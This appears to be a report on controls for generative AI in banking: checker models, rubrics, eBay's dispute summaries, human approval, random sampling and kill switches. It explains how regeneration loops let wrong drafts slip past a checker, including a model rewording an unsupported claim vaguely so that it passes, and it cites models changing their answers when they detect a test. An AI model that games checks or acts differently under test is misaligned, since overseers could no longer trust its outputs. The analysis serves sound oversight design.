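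A grounding check is narrower and checks each claim separately. Suppose a draft reads, "Closing your loan on 30 June will cost $14,723.00, including a $75 early-repayment fee, which we will waive if you pay by phone."

1. The checker splits the sentence into claims that could be true or false separately: the amount, the fee and the waiver.
2. Software finds the record that bears on each claim.
3. The checker decides whether the record supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it.
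4. Code flags the draft if any material claim lacks support.

Here the ledger supports the amount and the contract supports the fee, but no record mentions a waiver for paying by phone. The checker can flag the exact words about the waiver, which saves a reviewer time. Some of the Hong Kong chatbots cite a document and paragraph for each answer, which makes the source easier to find. The checker must still confirm that the source supports the statement, because a model can cite a real paragraph that does not. A grounding check also can't catch omissions, since every claim in the draft could be true even if it never mentions that the fee ends on 5 July.

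A panel has several models judge the same draft, and code combines their verdicts. Suppose three checkers each catch 80% of wrong drafts and wrongly flag 5% of correct ones, and their errors are unrelated. If a single flag stops a draft, 0.8% of wrong drafts get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but the panel also stops 14.3% of correct drafts. If two flags are required, the panel stops 0.7% of correct drafts but lets through 10.4% of wrong ones. Real panels will usually do worse, since models tend to make errors on the same items.

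### Writing and calibrating a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria with instructions for judging each one. According to the HKMA's report, the criteria should be unambiguous and measurable, which rules out "Is the reply helpful?" A rubric for the loan bank might look like the one below, which leaves out the payoff amount because code already checks it.

| Criterion | Fail the reply if | Example of a failure | Severity |
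|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | It is more or less certain about a fee than the contract is | "A $75 fee may apply" on 30 June | Critical |
| Promises | It offers a waiver, refund or deadline that no record supports | "We will waive the fee if you pay by phone" | Critical |
| Omissions | It leaves out a change within 30 days that would lower the customer's cost | No mention that the fee ends on 5 July | Critical |
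| Completeness | It ignores part of the question | Gives the amount but does not mention the fee | Major |
| Tone | It blames or pressures the customer | "You should have read your contract" | Minor |

The omissions criterion is the best argument for a checker model, because one general description covers failing to mention an expiring fee or, for example, an interest rate that falls next week.

Each criterion has a yes-or-no answer because a middle score on a scale from 1 to 5 gives software no clear basis for deciding whether to send an output. When eBay's reviewers rated model-generated evidence, they gave a 3 to about 574 of 770 items, a figure projected from the 318 with usable labels.

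To calibrate the rubric, the bank compares the checker's verdicts with those of two loan officers, who label each draft separately and then settle their differences. If the officers often disagree about a criterion, its wording is probably unclear, and no model will apply it consistently either.

A random sample of 400 drafts would contain only about eight wrong ones, too few to learn much from, so the bank adds wrong drafts from complaints and old logs and has staff plant errors in others. It should report results on the planted errors separately, because they may be easier to spot than real ones. The bank uses one set of drafts to revise the rubric, reading every case where the checker and the officers disagree, and keeps another set for a final test.

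Suppose the final set has 200 wrong drafts and 200 correct ones, and the checker flags 160 of the wrong ones and 10 of the correct ones. It catches 80% of wrong drafts (its recall) and flags 5% of correct ones. The margin of error on the recall is about 6 percentage points, but it would be about 18 points with only 20 wrong drafts. On a normal day with 200 wrong replies and 9,800 correct ones, the checker would flag 160 wrong replies and 490 correct ones, so about three in four flags would be false alarms.

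The bank has to repeat the test when it changes the policy or a supplier updates the checker. It should also repeat the test when it replaces the drafting model, since the new model will make different mistakes.

### What happens after a flag

The simplest response is to block the answer and send the customer a standard message, like one in the HKMA's report that apologises for not finding the information and gives a phone number. The customer doesn't receive a wrong answer but has to start again.

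Repair changes only the faulty part of a draft. Software can mask an account number or delete an unsupported sentence. Deletion is risky because, if it removes the sentence about a fee, the customer may conclude that there is no fee. A repaired draft needs to go through all the checks again.

The system can also escalate the draft to a person or regenerate the reply, either with the same prompt or with the checker's explanation added. Regeneration is attractive because it takes seconds and uses no staff time. The HKMA listed "self-correcting systems" among the aims of its second round, and eBay has built a system that regenerates drafts for payment disputes.

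### eBay's dispute summaries

When a buyer asks a card issuer to reverse a payment, the other side can contest the claim with a short summary of evidence such as tracking scans, proof of delivery and messages. The summary must follow the card network's rules, avoid certain terms and reveal no private data. In the older design that Agaram Sundar and Morabia describe, a model wrote one draft and separate services checked it for private data and unsuitable content. Drafts that failed these checks went to staff or back to the model. Each extra service added delay, and different teams coded similar rules in different ways.

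The new system puts all the checks in one place. It first extracts text from any images, standardises it and masks personal identifiers. A model then writes several candidate summaries in parallel. Each check *j* gives a candidate *y* a score *g*ⱼ(*y*) from 0 to 1 and has a weight *w*ⱼ. Some checks are fixed rules on format or forbidden terms, while others, such as content moderation, can use a checker model. The compliance score is the weighted average:

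C(y) = Σ wⱼ gⱼ(y) / Σ wⱼ

The system keeps the candidate with the highest score so far. It stops when that score reaches a threshold and otherwise generates more candidates until time runs out.

A typical run makes 5 attempts within 20 seconds and reaches 91% compliance. The paper defines the compliance percentage as 100 × C(y), so 91% appears to be the score of a typical summary, not the share of summaries that pass every check. The paper does not report the weights, how many cases go to people, or how a single draft would have scored, so readers cannot tell how much the extra attempts help.

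The checks also depend on how accurately the software reads the images. Five analysts rated the text extraction in 70 cases, with a median score of 3.2 out of 5. They gave one clean chat image 4.4 on average, and all gave 1 to a label or receipt that the software had failed to analyse. If the software misreads a delivery date, a summary that repeats the wrong date will still match the text that the checks receive.

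The most striking figures are the shares of disputes won.

| Disputes | With AI summaries | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 301 of 659 (45.7%) | 536 of 1,548 (34.6%) | 11.0 points |
| Fraud | 253 of 501 (50.5%) | 345 of 708 (48.7%) | 1.8 points |
| Item not received | 46 of 152 (30.3%) | 191 of 840 (22.7%) | 7.5 points |

Nobody assigned the disputes to the two groups at random. Agaram Sundar and Morabia acknowledge this, call the differences associations, and name case mix as one possible cause. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much case mix matters.

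Both groups won fraud disputes far more often than disputes over missing items. Fraud made up 77% of the AI group (501 of the 653 disputes in the two lower rows, which leave out six of the 659) but only 46% of the comparison group. If the comparison group had kept its own win rates but had the AI group's mix, it would have won

0.767 × 48.7% + 0.233 × 22.7% = 42.7%

of its disputes. The AI group won 45.8% of those 653, so the gap shrinks to 3.1 points. The calculation can also run the other way. With the comparison group's mix, the AI group would have won 39.5%, against 34.6%, a gap of 4.9 points. Case mix therefore accounts for roughly 6 to 8 of the 11 points. What remains could be chance, since an approximate 95% interval includes zero in both calculations (−1.6 to 7.9 points and −0.1 to 9.9).

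The AI group won 41.4% of the money in dispute and the comparison group won 22.3%, a gap of 19.1 points. But the gap was only 7.2 points among fraud disputes and 7.6 among missing-item disputes, so most of the overall gap again comes from the two groups having different mixes of dispute types.

Even a well-designed trial of dispute win rates would not show whether the checks reduce errors, because a card issuer might accept a persuasive summary that contains a mistake.

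### A good average can hide a serious failure

With a weighted average, a reply can fail one check and still pass overall. Suppose the loan bank gives weights of 5 to privacy, 5 to unsuitable content, 4 to format, 4 to required content and 2 to the accuracy of the fee wording. A reply that gets only the fee wrong scores 18 out of 20, or 90%, so it would still go to the customer if the threshold were 90%.

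Giving the fee check more weight would fix this example but not the general problem. A draft can fail a check completely and still pass overall if that check's share of the total weight is no more than 1 minus the threshold. With a threshold of 90%, every critical check would need more than a tenth of the weight, so the bank could have at most nine of them. Even then, a draft that scores 0.5 on a check with 15% of the weight loses only 7.5 points and can still pass. eBay's 91% could mean either that a typical summary falls slightly short on many checks or that it fails one outright.

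The better design excludes critical checks from the average score. The system sends a reply only if it passes every critical check, and uses the score to choose among those that pass.

eBay's published algorithm can also return output that scores below the threshold. The loop ends when a candidate reaches the threshold or time runs out, and it returns the best candidate so far in both cases. A second algorithm calls this loop and returns the result without comparing its score with the threshold, although a comment on that line states that the system returns only compliant output. The paper's diagram of the same process includes a route, missing from the algorithms, that sends low-scoring and high-risk cases to human review.

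eBay's live software may well follow the diagram. But a firm that copied the algorithm would send out a summary with a score of 60% whenever it found nothing better in time. The missing step is short: if the best score is below the threshold, send the case to a person and release nothing.

### Regenerating until a check passes

Regenerating a flagged draft is riskier than it seems, even with a sensible threshold, because each retry is another chance for the checker to miss a wrong answer.

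Suppose the loan bank's 200 daily errors come from 200 hard requests, where a record is missing or a clause is confusing, and the model gets these wrong every time. It always gets the other 9,800 right. As in the calibration test, the checker flags 80% of wrong drafts and 5% of correct ones, and its verdict on each draft is independent of its earlier verdicts. The bank can send every flagged draft to staff, or it can have the model redraft flagged answers, up to five drafts per request, and send staff only the requests where the checker flags all five.

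| Result per day | One draft | Up to five drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies that reach customers | 40 | 134 |
| Hard requests that go to staff | 160 | 66 |
| Correct replies that staff review for nothing | 490 | 0 |

The checker has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of catching five wrong drafts in a row, so about two-thirds of the hard requests end with a wrong reply to the customer. The staff queue falls from 650 cases to 66, so a manager who watched only the queue would think the change had worked very well.

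The real increase could be smaller. If the checker always misses certain errors and always catches the rest, new wording makes no difference and 40 wrong replies still go out. If the model's mistakes are occasional slips, the next draft will probably be right, so regeneration helps most in that case. The increase happens when the model keeps getting the same request wrong and the checker's verdict depends on the phrasing.

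Keeping the highest-scoring of several drafts creates the same pressure. A checker's score reflects both the draft's quality and the checker's own error, so the top-scoring draft tends to be one the checker has overrated. Sending the checker's feedback to the model can make this worse. If the checker flags "there is no fee" because no record supports it, the model may rewrite the sentence as "fees are subject to your agreement", which passes the check but doesn't tell the customer what she owes.

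Agaram Sundar and Morabia's cost formula has no term for a wrong output that passes. They estimate the expected cost as the price of a model call times the number of calls, plus the cost of handling a case by hand times the number of such cases. In the loan example, retries save 584 reviews a day but add 94 wrong replies. If a review costs $3, the bank saves $1,752 a day before paying for the extra model calls. That is worthwhile only if each additional wrong reply costs less than about $19, including the cost to the customer.

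Retries are much safer when the failed check is an exact rule. Any draft with the wrong payoff amount will fail the ledger test, no matter how many times the model retries. When a checker model flags a draft, the bank could allow one retry and then escalate. It could also let a different checker that took no part in choosing the draft make the final decision, though this helps only if the two checkers make different mistakes.

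Whatever limit it chooses, the bank should log the rejected drafts and record which replies needed a retry. In the example, about 0.4% of the replies that pass at the first attempt are wrong (40 of 9,350), compared with 16% of those that pass only after a retry (94 of 584). If staff have time to read only some of the replies before they go out, they should start with the ones that needed a retry.

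## The case for human approval before an output takes effect

Fixed rules and checker models compare a draft with the bank's records, so they can't catch errors in those records. Suppose the car-loan customer made an extra payment last week, but it went into a holding account because someone mistyped her loan number. The ledger still shows $14,600 in principal. The draft quotes $14,723.00, the payoff rule computes the same figure, and the grounding check finds support for it. A loan officer who spoke to the customer yesterday about the missing payment would stop the letter.

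The best argument for human approval is that people sometimes know things that nobody put into the system. This supports approval by someone who deals with the customer, or who can at least open the call notes and phone the branch. A reviewer who sees only the ledger, the contract and the draft has no more information than the checker model.

A person can also be held responsible for a decision. A manager, a regulator or a court can ask her why she refused a loan, and she can lose her job over the decision. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), which covers AI use in state government, says a reviewer should be able to state honestly "I am responsible for this" before releasing the work.

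Accountability doesn't strictly require someone to approve each output. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, makes this point in its June 2026 draft guidance for firms, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Under the draft, firms and individuals stay accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring. Approval adds a named person who looked at the particular case before the output took effect.

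Human approval matters most when nobody can undo the output, such as a payment to a thief, because monitoring would reveal the error only after the loss.

### What regulators and banks ask for

FINRA is the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Its *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, lists agents that act "without human validation and approval" among the risks and suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that earlier editions did not discuss the risks of agents. But the wording is mild, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the report as expecting some human oversight, modified quality-control testing, or both, so a broker might satisfy it without approving each output.

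The FSB took a firmer line in its final guidance in October. According to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, the FSB said firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. It also dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This matters for anyone who models the review step on the four-eyes principle, because an approver who knows a colleague's habits has some idea where that colleague makes mistakes, but may have much less idea where a model will.

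*MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities, under guidelines it issued in October. Firms can fit their controls to the nature and scale of their AI use. A separate framework for agents, SAFR, deals more directly with approval. According to Fintech News Singapore, it covers how a firm authorises an agent's actions, when human oversight starts and what the firm records. MAS has not committed to making it mandatory.

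None of these regulators asks for a person to approve everything. Daly (2026) reports in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have restricted or blocked other companies' agents because the banks struggle to tell which activity the customer authorised. The restrictions show that these banks care about authorisation, but they are little evidence of how the banks review their own models' output.

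### Choosing the review points

The most useful list of criteria for deciding how closely people should be involved comes from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). In November 2026 the OCC gave its bank examiners a framework for assessing AI, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. The framework sets no enforceable requirements. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's four main factors for this decision.

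Consequence is the harm a wrong output would do. Autonomy is how much the system can do before a person acts. The OCC points out that a simple rules-based agent with permission to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Reversibility is whether the bank can undo the result, which should include putting the customer back where she would have been without the error.

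The remaining factor, operating volume, can count for or against human approval. A fault repeated in thousands of letters does more damage than the same fault in ten, but thousands of letters are also expensive to read. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), a reader's letter to The Business Times, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent, against 20 to 25% for the model's own processing.

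At the loan bank, reviewing all 10,000 replies at $3 each costs $30,000 a day, or $150 for each of the 200 wrong ones. Reviewing only the 650 replies that the checker flags costs $1,950, or about $12 for each of the 160 wrong ones among them. To find the last 40, staff would have to review the other 9,350 replies, at about $700 per error. These figures assume that reviewers catch every error they read. Spending $700 to find an error might be worth it for a mistaken payment of $20,000, but hardly for a late-fee query.

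So the bank has to choose by type of output. The volumes below are invented.

| Output | Consequence | Autonomy | Reversibility | Daily volume | Review point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal summary | Low, if staff use it as background | Low: a colleague decides what to do with it | Easy to correct | 3,000 | No approval; staff check a weekly sample |
| Client letter | Moderate, higher if it promises money | High: it goes out unless a check stops it | Partial: the customer may already have acted | 10,000 | A person approves flagged letters and any that offer a waiver or refund |
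| Credit refusal | High for the applicant | Low: the model only recommends | Partial: a later approval may come too late | 80 | A credit officer decides every case |
| Payment | High | High: an agent can start it | Often none | 2,000 | A person approves large payments and those to new payees |

An internal summary needs the least review, but only while staff use it as background. Suppose a model summarises an applicant's bank statements and leaves out that her income fell because she was on parental leave. If a credit officer relies on that summary, it becomes part of a credit decision. The bank should therefore base the level of review on how the summary is used, and the officer should also have the statements.

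Client letters need a trigger for human review besides the checker's flag. A waiver costs the bank money and raises a customer's expectations, so code can send every letter containing a waiver or refund to a person, whether or not the checker flags it.

Credit refusals are few enough for officers to decide them all. At 15 minutes each, 80 cases take 20 hours, about a working day for three people. The FSB's draft also lists customer appeals against AI-enabled loan denials as a form of oversight. Appeals are useful, but they only help applicants who suspect a mistake, and by the time they appeal, the car they wanted may have been sold. The bank should also review a sample of the approvals, because a mistaken approval can leave a customer with a debt she cannot repay, and she is unlikely to appeal it.

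For payments, the FSB's draft suggests requiring human approval or dual authorisation above a set value, and giving agents no direct access to payment systems. The limit should cover the day's total to each payee as well as single payments. The approval has to be tied to the exact account, amount and date. If the agent changes any of these afterwards, the approval should lapse, because otherwise the bank will make a payment the reviewer didn't approve.

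Some firms will also want a low confidence score from the model to trigger human review. The FSB gives this as an example of when a person might step in. It is a sensible extra trigger, but relying on it alone is dangerous because an output can be wrong even when its score is high. A credit refusal should therefore go to an officer whatever the score.

Review points also go out of date. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, told Daly that firms should reassess their controls when they update a model, connect a new tool, change a prompt or give an agent a broader mandate. He said the extent of the reassessment should depend on the risk. It is harder to adjust a mandate while the agent is running. The Business Times letter-writer asked a senior leader at a global bank whether that was possible, and the banker said the question needed further analysis.

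### What the reviewer sees

Suppose the payoff letter reaches a reviewer because the checker flagged the word "may". If her screen shows only the draft, a red warning and an "approve" button, she has to open the ledger and the contract in other windows to review the letter properly, and on a busy afternoon she probably won't. A better screen puts the evidence next to each claim.

| In the draft | In the records | For the reviewer to settle |
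|---|---|---|
| "$14,723.00 on 30 June" | Ledger: $14,600 principal plus 20 days at $2.40. Contract: $75 fee | Nothing, unless she doubts the ledger; code has checked the sum |
| "A $75 fee may apply" | Contract: the fee applies before 5 July | Is "may" right for 30 June? |
| (no mention) | Contract: no fee from 5 July | Should the letter tell her that waiting five days would save $63? |
| (no mention) | Call note, yesterday: customer asked about a missing payment | Is the balance right? |

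A designer could easily forget the last two rows. A screen that starts from the draft's claims has nowhere to show an omission, so the software has to bring up relevant records that the draft does not use. It should copy the passages directly from the source, with the surrounding lines. If the model paraphrases the contract, the reviewer may check the model's mistake against the model's own summary.

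The bank also has to decide whether reviewers see the model's answer before they form their own view. Showing it first saves time, but a reviewer who has just read a fluent answer may look for reasons to agree with it. This over-reliance on a machine's output is called automation bias. If the bank holds the answer back, the reviewer has to form a view from the records, and any disagreement with the model becomes visible.

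For credit refusals, where the answer is short and the stakes are high, it makes sense for the officer to record her decision and main reason before she sees the model's. For letters, this would mean writing thousands of replies twice, so the bank could instead ask the reviewer one narrow question before showing the draft, such as "Does a fee apply on 30 June?" In both cases, the bank should hide the model's confidence score until the reviewer has answered.

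### Approving, editing and deciding afresh

Firms often call all of this "human review", but a reviewer can do three quite different jobs.

A reviewer who approves a model's draft decides whether it is acceptable. For example, one sensible loan officer would grant a borderline application and another would refuse it. If the model recommends refusal, the reviewer finds the reasons fair and approves the refusal. If the model had recommended granting the loan, she might have approved that too. Her review rules out an unreasonable decision, but the model's recommendation determines which reasonable decision is made.

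When the reviewer edits a letter, she takes over part of the drafting. She may change "may apply" to "applies" and miss the expiry date two lines below, because fixing one fault can feel like finishing the job. An edited letter should go through the fixed rules again, like any repaired draft.

The bank gets a second opinion only when the credit officer decides afresh from the records, without seeing the model's answer. This kind of review takes the longest and is wasted on a routine letter. The log should record which of the three kinds of review she did, since "reviewed by a credit officer" could describe any of them.

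### Overrides and disagreements

Under the FSB's test, oversight is meaningful if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. In practice, a reviewer should be able to stop any output without asking her manager, but releasing an output that a critical rule has blocked should be harder. If the payoff rule blocks a quote of $14,648.00 and the reviewer believes that the bank waived the fee, she should send the case to loan servicing, who can confirm the waiver and correct the record so that the quote passes. If reviewers can click past the rule, those under pressure will learn to do so.

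When an officer disagrees with the model about a loan, her decision stands and she gives a reason. If two officers disagree, a senior colleague decides, because using the model to break the tie would return the decision to it in the cases people find hardest. Payments need a stricter rule. If a payment requires dual authorisation and one person refuses, it does not go through.

The FSB's draft recommends tracking overrides and using the patterns in them to improve both the model and the review. It also recommends that the staff who monitor a system after launch not be the ones who built it. The bank shouldn't assume every override is correct, though, because a reviewer can also be wrong about the fee, and a model tuned on her mistakes will repeat them.

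### Full queues and missed deadlines

Every review step needs a rule for cases that nobody reviews in time. Releasing the output after, say, four hours lets it take effect without human approval, though this is tempting because customers are waiting and most drafts are fine.

Suppose the loan bank sends flagged replies automatically when nobody reviews them in time. On a day when several reviewers are ill, the team reads 450 of the 650 flagged replies and the other 200 go out unread. About a quarter of flagged replies are wrong, so roughly 49 of those 200 are wrong. The checker already misses 40 wrong replies, so the total sent more than doubles to 89, even if the reviewers make no mistakes on the replies they read.

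Releasing an output when its review times out removes the control, because the output takes effect even if nobody approves it. It also removes the control when review is most needed. If a faulty update doubles the number of bad drafts, the queue fills and the system starts releasing them unreviewed. Someone trying to push through a fraudulent payment could also fill the queue on purpose.

By default, the software should hold an output until someone approves it, and the bank should have a plan for each type of output that is held. A customer waiting for a letter can get a short message that staff are checking the figures, with a date for the answer and a phone number. A credit application stays open and moves to another officer. A payment goes to a second approver well before the cut-off time, then to a duty manager. If nobody approves it, the bank cancels it and tells the customer. Cancelling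 can also do harm, for example if the money was for a house purchase that day, which is why the second approver needs to get the payment early.

Staff should review cases by consequence and deadline rather than order of arrival. The system should rerun its checks on any output that has waited before releasing it, because the customer may have made a payment in the meantime. If the queue passes a set size, the bank should slow or switch off the drafting system until staff catch up. The FSB describes a graduated version of this "kill switch", in which work moves from the automated system back to people.

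Some outputs should take effect before a person approves them. If a model detects that a thief is using a customer's card, waiting for approval lets the thief keep spending. It is usually better to freeze the card immediately and have a person review the freeze within minutes, because the bank can unfreeze a card more easily than it can recover the money. The safest default is the outcome the bank can most easily undo, which usually means holding the output.

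### When approval becomes a formality

The main objection to human approval is that reviewers stop reading carefully. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of good drafts expects the next one to be good, and her manager measures how many she clears. The firm then pays for careful review but gets little of it. It may even be worse off than with no review if its engineers become less careful because they think a person will catch whatever they miss.

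A reviewer's approval rate says little about whether they are reading the replies unless we know how many were wrong to begin with. The FSB's draft suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve without changes. But about 99.6% of the loan bank's unflagged replies are right, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Only about 75% of the flagged replies are right, so a reviewer who approves 97% of those unchanged is probably not reading them.

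Defenders of human approval reply that this is an argument against bad review. They would give trained reviewers fewer cases, put the evidence in front of them, and let them refuse approval without penalty. The FSB's draft adds that performance measures should reward the quality of a reviewer's decisions. At the loan bank, reviewers would read 650 letters a day instead of 10,000. At perhaps five minutes each, that would take 54 hours, or about seven people. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers would then catch many more errors.

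The reply is reasonable, but it considerably weakens the case for human approval. If people read only what the checker flags, they never see the 40 wrong letters it misses, however well trained they are. Catching those letters depends on the checker, and the reviewer mostly clears up its false alarms. Human approval is the main safeguard only where a person reviews every case, flagged or not, as with the credit refusals and the large payments. Similarly, the loan officer who knows about the extra payment in the holding account can stop the letter only if it is sent to her, and in this example it reached anyone only because of the word "may".

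## The case for monitoring results instead of approving each output

People who favour monitoring point to the roughly 40 wrong replies that the loan bank still sends each day because its checker misses them. They argue that no bank can afford to have someone approve every output, so some errors will always reach customers. In their view, the bank should therefore measure how many do, be able to stop the system when the number rises, and make a named executive accountable for the total.

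They also think approval can do harm. A manager who sees that staff reviewed all 650 flagged letters may conclude that the bank's letters are right, although she can't judge the other 9,350 from those reviews. When a wrong letter does get through, the obvious person to blame is the reviewer who approved it, though she didn't choose the model, write the rules or decide how many letters she had to read. The executive who runs the service can change all three.

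Some regulators now make similar arguments. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, a May article for Risk.net, that Bank of England and Financial Stability Board executives had suggested it was more important to retain overall accountability. In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, Bank deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to depend on a person to check everything that agents do, and that more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability may be needed. Seers (2026) called this a potential shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

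Breeden's point is narrower than the case for monitoring. She doubted that people could approve *all* the actions of agents that trade, shop and pay. A bank could agree with her and still have someone approve every large payment.

The FSB's June draft points to a "human-in-command" model for agents, according to The Asian Banker. In this model, people set the limits on what an agent may do but don't approve its individual decisions. However, the FSB's final guidance in October also calls for clear triggers for human approval, The Express Tribune reported.

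At Bank of England roundtables in late 2025, several participants from banks and insurers wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes (Bank of England, 2026). Monitoring would also save their firms the cost of approving each output, so their preference is weak evidence that it works.

### Joseph Breeden's overseer

The most developed design comes from Joseph Breeden, who runs the forecasting firm Deep Future Analytics. In *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (2025), he argues that testing a language model before launch is necessary but gives limited assurance, because customers will ask things that no test included. He also cites research in which models changed their answers when they detected a test. He calls reliance on a human in the loop one of the "great fallacies" of AI oversight, because people's attention fades when errors are rare.

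His alternative works as follows.

1. Staff write a list of assertions, which are statements that must be true of any compliant message.
2. A second model, the overseer, samples messages from the live system and compares each one with each assertion.
3. Software archives the messages that agree with the assertions.
4. Doubtful messages go to a dashboard, where people review them.

The overseer is a checker model, but it can check messages after customers have received them. At the loan bank, one assertion might be "Every fee in the reply appears in the customer's contract, with the same amount and conditions." In earlier research, a judging model shared the biases of the model it judged, and Breeden thinks specific assertions solve this problem. They leave the overseer much less to interpret than a question like "Is this message ethically biased?", which requires it to decide what bias means.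 That should help, though both models could still misread the same clause in a contract. The design is promising but has no published evidence behind it. Breeden gives no error rates for the overseer, and his firm's business includes AI monitoring.

Breeden's shorter article, *Model Risk Management for Large Language Models in Financial Services*, adds that the same overseer can score human agents, so a bank could compare its chatbot with its call centre instead of with perfection. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because two services with the same error rate can carry different risks. One employee's misunderstanding affects the customers she speaks to, while a model, as Corporate Compliance Insights points out, can repeat one fault across thousands of decisions before anyone notices.

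### Checking what nobody flagged

The archive is the weak point in Breeden's design, because people see only the messages that the overseer flags. If an update to the drafting model added 300 wrong replies a day of a kind that the overseer never flags, the dashboard would look the same. Shankar S, an individual respondent to the FSB's consultation, makes a related objection to using a low confidence score to trigger human review, because the score comes from the system that the person is meant to oversee.

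The remedy is to draw a random sample from the replies that nobody flagged and have people check them against the records. Suppose the loan bank checks 300 of the day's 9,350 unflagged replies and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean sample is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If the bank checks a sample of 300 replies and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and at higher rates it would be smaller still. For other sample sizes, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of replies checked, provided none contain errors.

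This offers the bank only limited reassurance, since a 1% error rate would still mean about 93 wrong replies a day out of 9,350. At the actual rate of 40 wrong replies a day, about 28% of 300-reply samples would contain no errors. To lower the upper limit on the error rate to 0.1%, the bank would need to check 3,000 replies and find no errors. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours, compared with 25 hours for 300.

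The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every error in the sample. If the reviewer catches only half of them, finding no errors in a sample of 300 rules out only error rates above about 2%.

Sampling unflagged replies is also the only way to measure how many errors the checker misses in live use. Reviewers find 160 errors among the 650 flagged replies. If the sample of 300 unflagged replies contains one error, the best estimate is about 31 misses a day, for a recall of 84% (160 of 191). But one error in 300 is consistent with anything from about 1 to 170 misses a day, so the recall could be as low as 48%. The bank can narrow this range by pooling several weeks of samples, as long as nobody changes the system in that time.

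### Rare errors that cost a lot

A simple random sample gives every reply the same chance of selection, which is inefficient when a few replies matter far more than the rest. Suppose 100 of the 9,350 replies go to customers who can't make their next payment, and a wrong deadline in one of these could lead to a customer losing her car. Five of the 100 are wrong, and so are 35 of the other 9,250. A random sample of 300 will include about three of the 100 and has only a 15% chance of including any of the five wrong ones.

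For the same effort, the bank could check all 100 hardship replies and 200 of the others. It then has to weight the results. If staff find five errors in the first group and one in the second, the raw rate is 6 in 300, or 2%. That is much too high, because hardship replies make up a third of the sample but only about 1% of the mail. The weighted estimate is

(100 × 5% + 9,250 × 0.5%) / 9,350 = 0.55%,

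or about 51 wrong replies a day.

The bank should track the cost of errors as well as their number. If a hardship error costs $5,000 on average and any other error costs $20, the five hardship errors cost $25,000 a day and the other 35 cost $700, a difference that the error rate alone would not show.

For some errors, no practical sample is big enough. To show that fewer than 1 payment in 10,000 goes to the wrong account, the bank would have to check about 30,000 payments without finding an error. At 2,000 payments a day, that means checking every payment for 15 days.

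Because reading samples is slow, the bank should also track signals that software can count continuously, such as how often the payoff rule blocks a draft or how many replies mention a waiver. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), one member of this forum of firms, academics and regulators thought errors may become hard to detect from outputs, so firms may have to monitor a system's individual components in real time. If retrieval starts fetching old contracts, a count of contracts by date could reveal the problem within the hour, before anyone reads a sampled letter.

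### Releasing a new version in stages

The easiest way to limit harm is to expose few customers to a new version at first. The loan bank might let a new drafting model answer 1% of messages, then 10%, then half, raising the share only if the new model's error rate is no higher than the old model's. If the new model gets a tenth of its replies wrong, the first stage produces 10 wrong drafts a day, compared with 1,000 at full release. Smaller faults take longer to detect at this stage, because at 100 replies a day the bank needs three days to collect a sample of 300.

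Once the new version is handling all the mail, the bank needs a rule for when to stop it. Suppose staff check 300 unflagged replies a week, and the bank stops the system if they find four or more errors. At the usual rate of 40 wrong replies a day, they would find that many by chance about one week in 24. If a faulty update raises the error rate to 2%, they have about an 85% chance of finding enough errors in a week to stop the system. By the end of that week, about 1,300 wrong replies will have gone out.

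Stopping often means a rollback to the last version that worked. The bank should restore the model, the instructions, the rules and the document library together, because any of them could be the cause. A bank that rents its model may not have this option if the supplier has withdrawn the old version. Members of the Bank of England's consortium discussed how little control firms may have over suppliers' changes, which often come at short notice.

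### Stop switches

A stop switch, or kill switch, shuts the system down completely. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that someone must already have the authority to use it when an incident begins. At the loan bank, the employee on duty should be able to stop the drafting system at once and explain afterwards.

She also needs a fallback for the model. Breeden warns that firms without one will keep running a malfunctioning model long after they know about the fault, because shutting it down is so expensive. Writing 10,000 replies a day by hand, at five minutes each, would take more than 800 hours, so the bank can't hand all the work to staff. It could send payoff quotes from a coded template, give staff the urgent cases, and tell other customers when to expect an answer. Breeden recommends keeping a simpler model in use for a small share of the work, so it is ready when the main one fails.

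A kill switch that stops too much also causes harm. Some consortium members questioned whether a kill switch that shut down a faulty system could also impede payments across the financial system. Others thought predefined circuit breakers might suit certain higher-risk uses. The loan bank would do better with several narrow switches, such as one that stops the agent from starting new payments but lets through those that staff have already approved.

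Central banker Sarah Breeden also raised the possibility of limits or kill switches on trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown. In September, Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had called for an AI kill switch.

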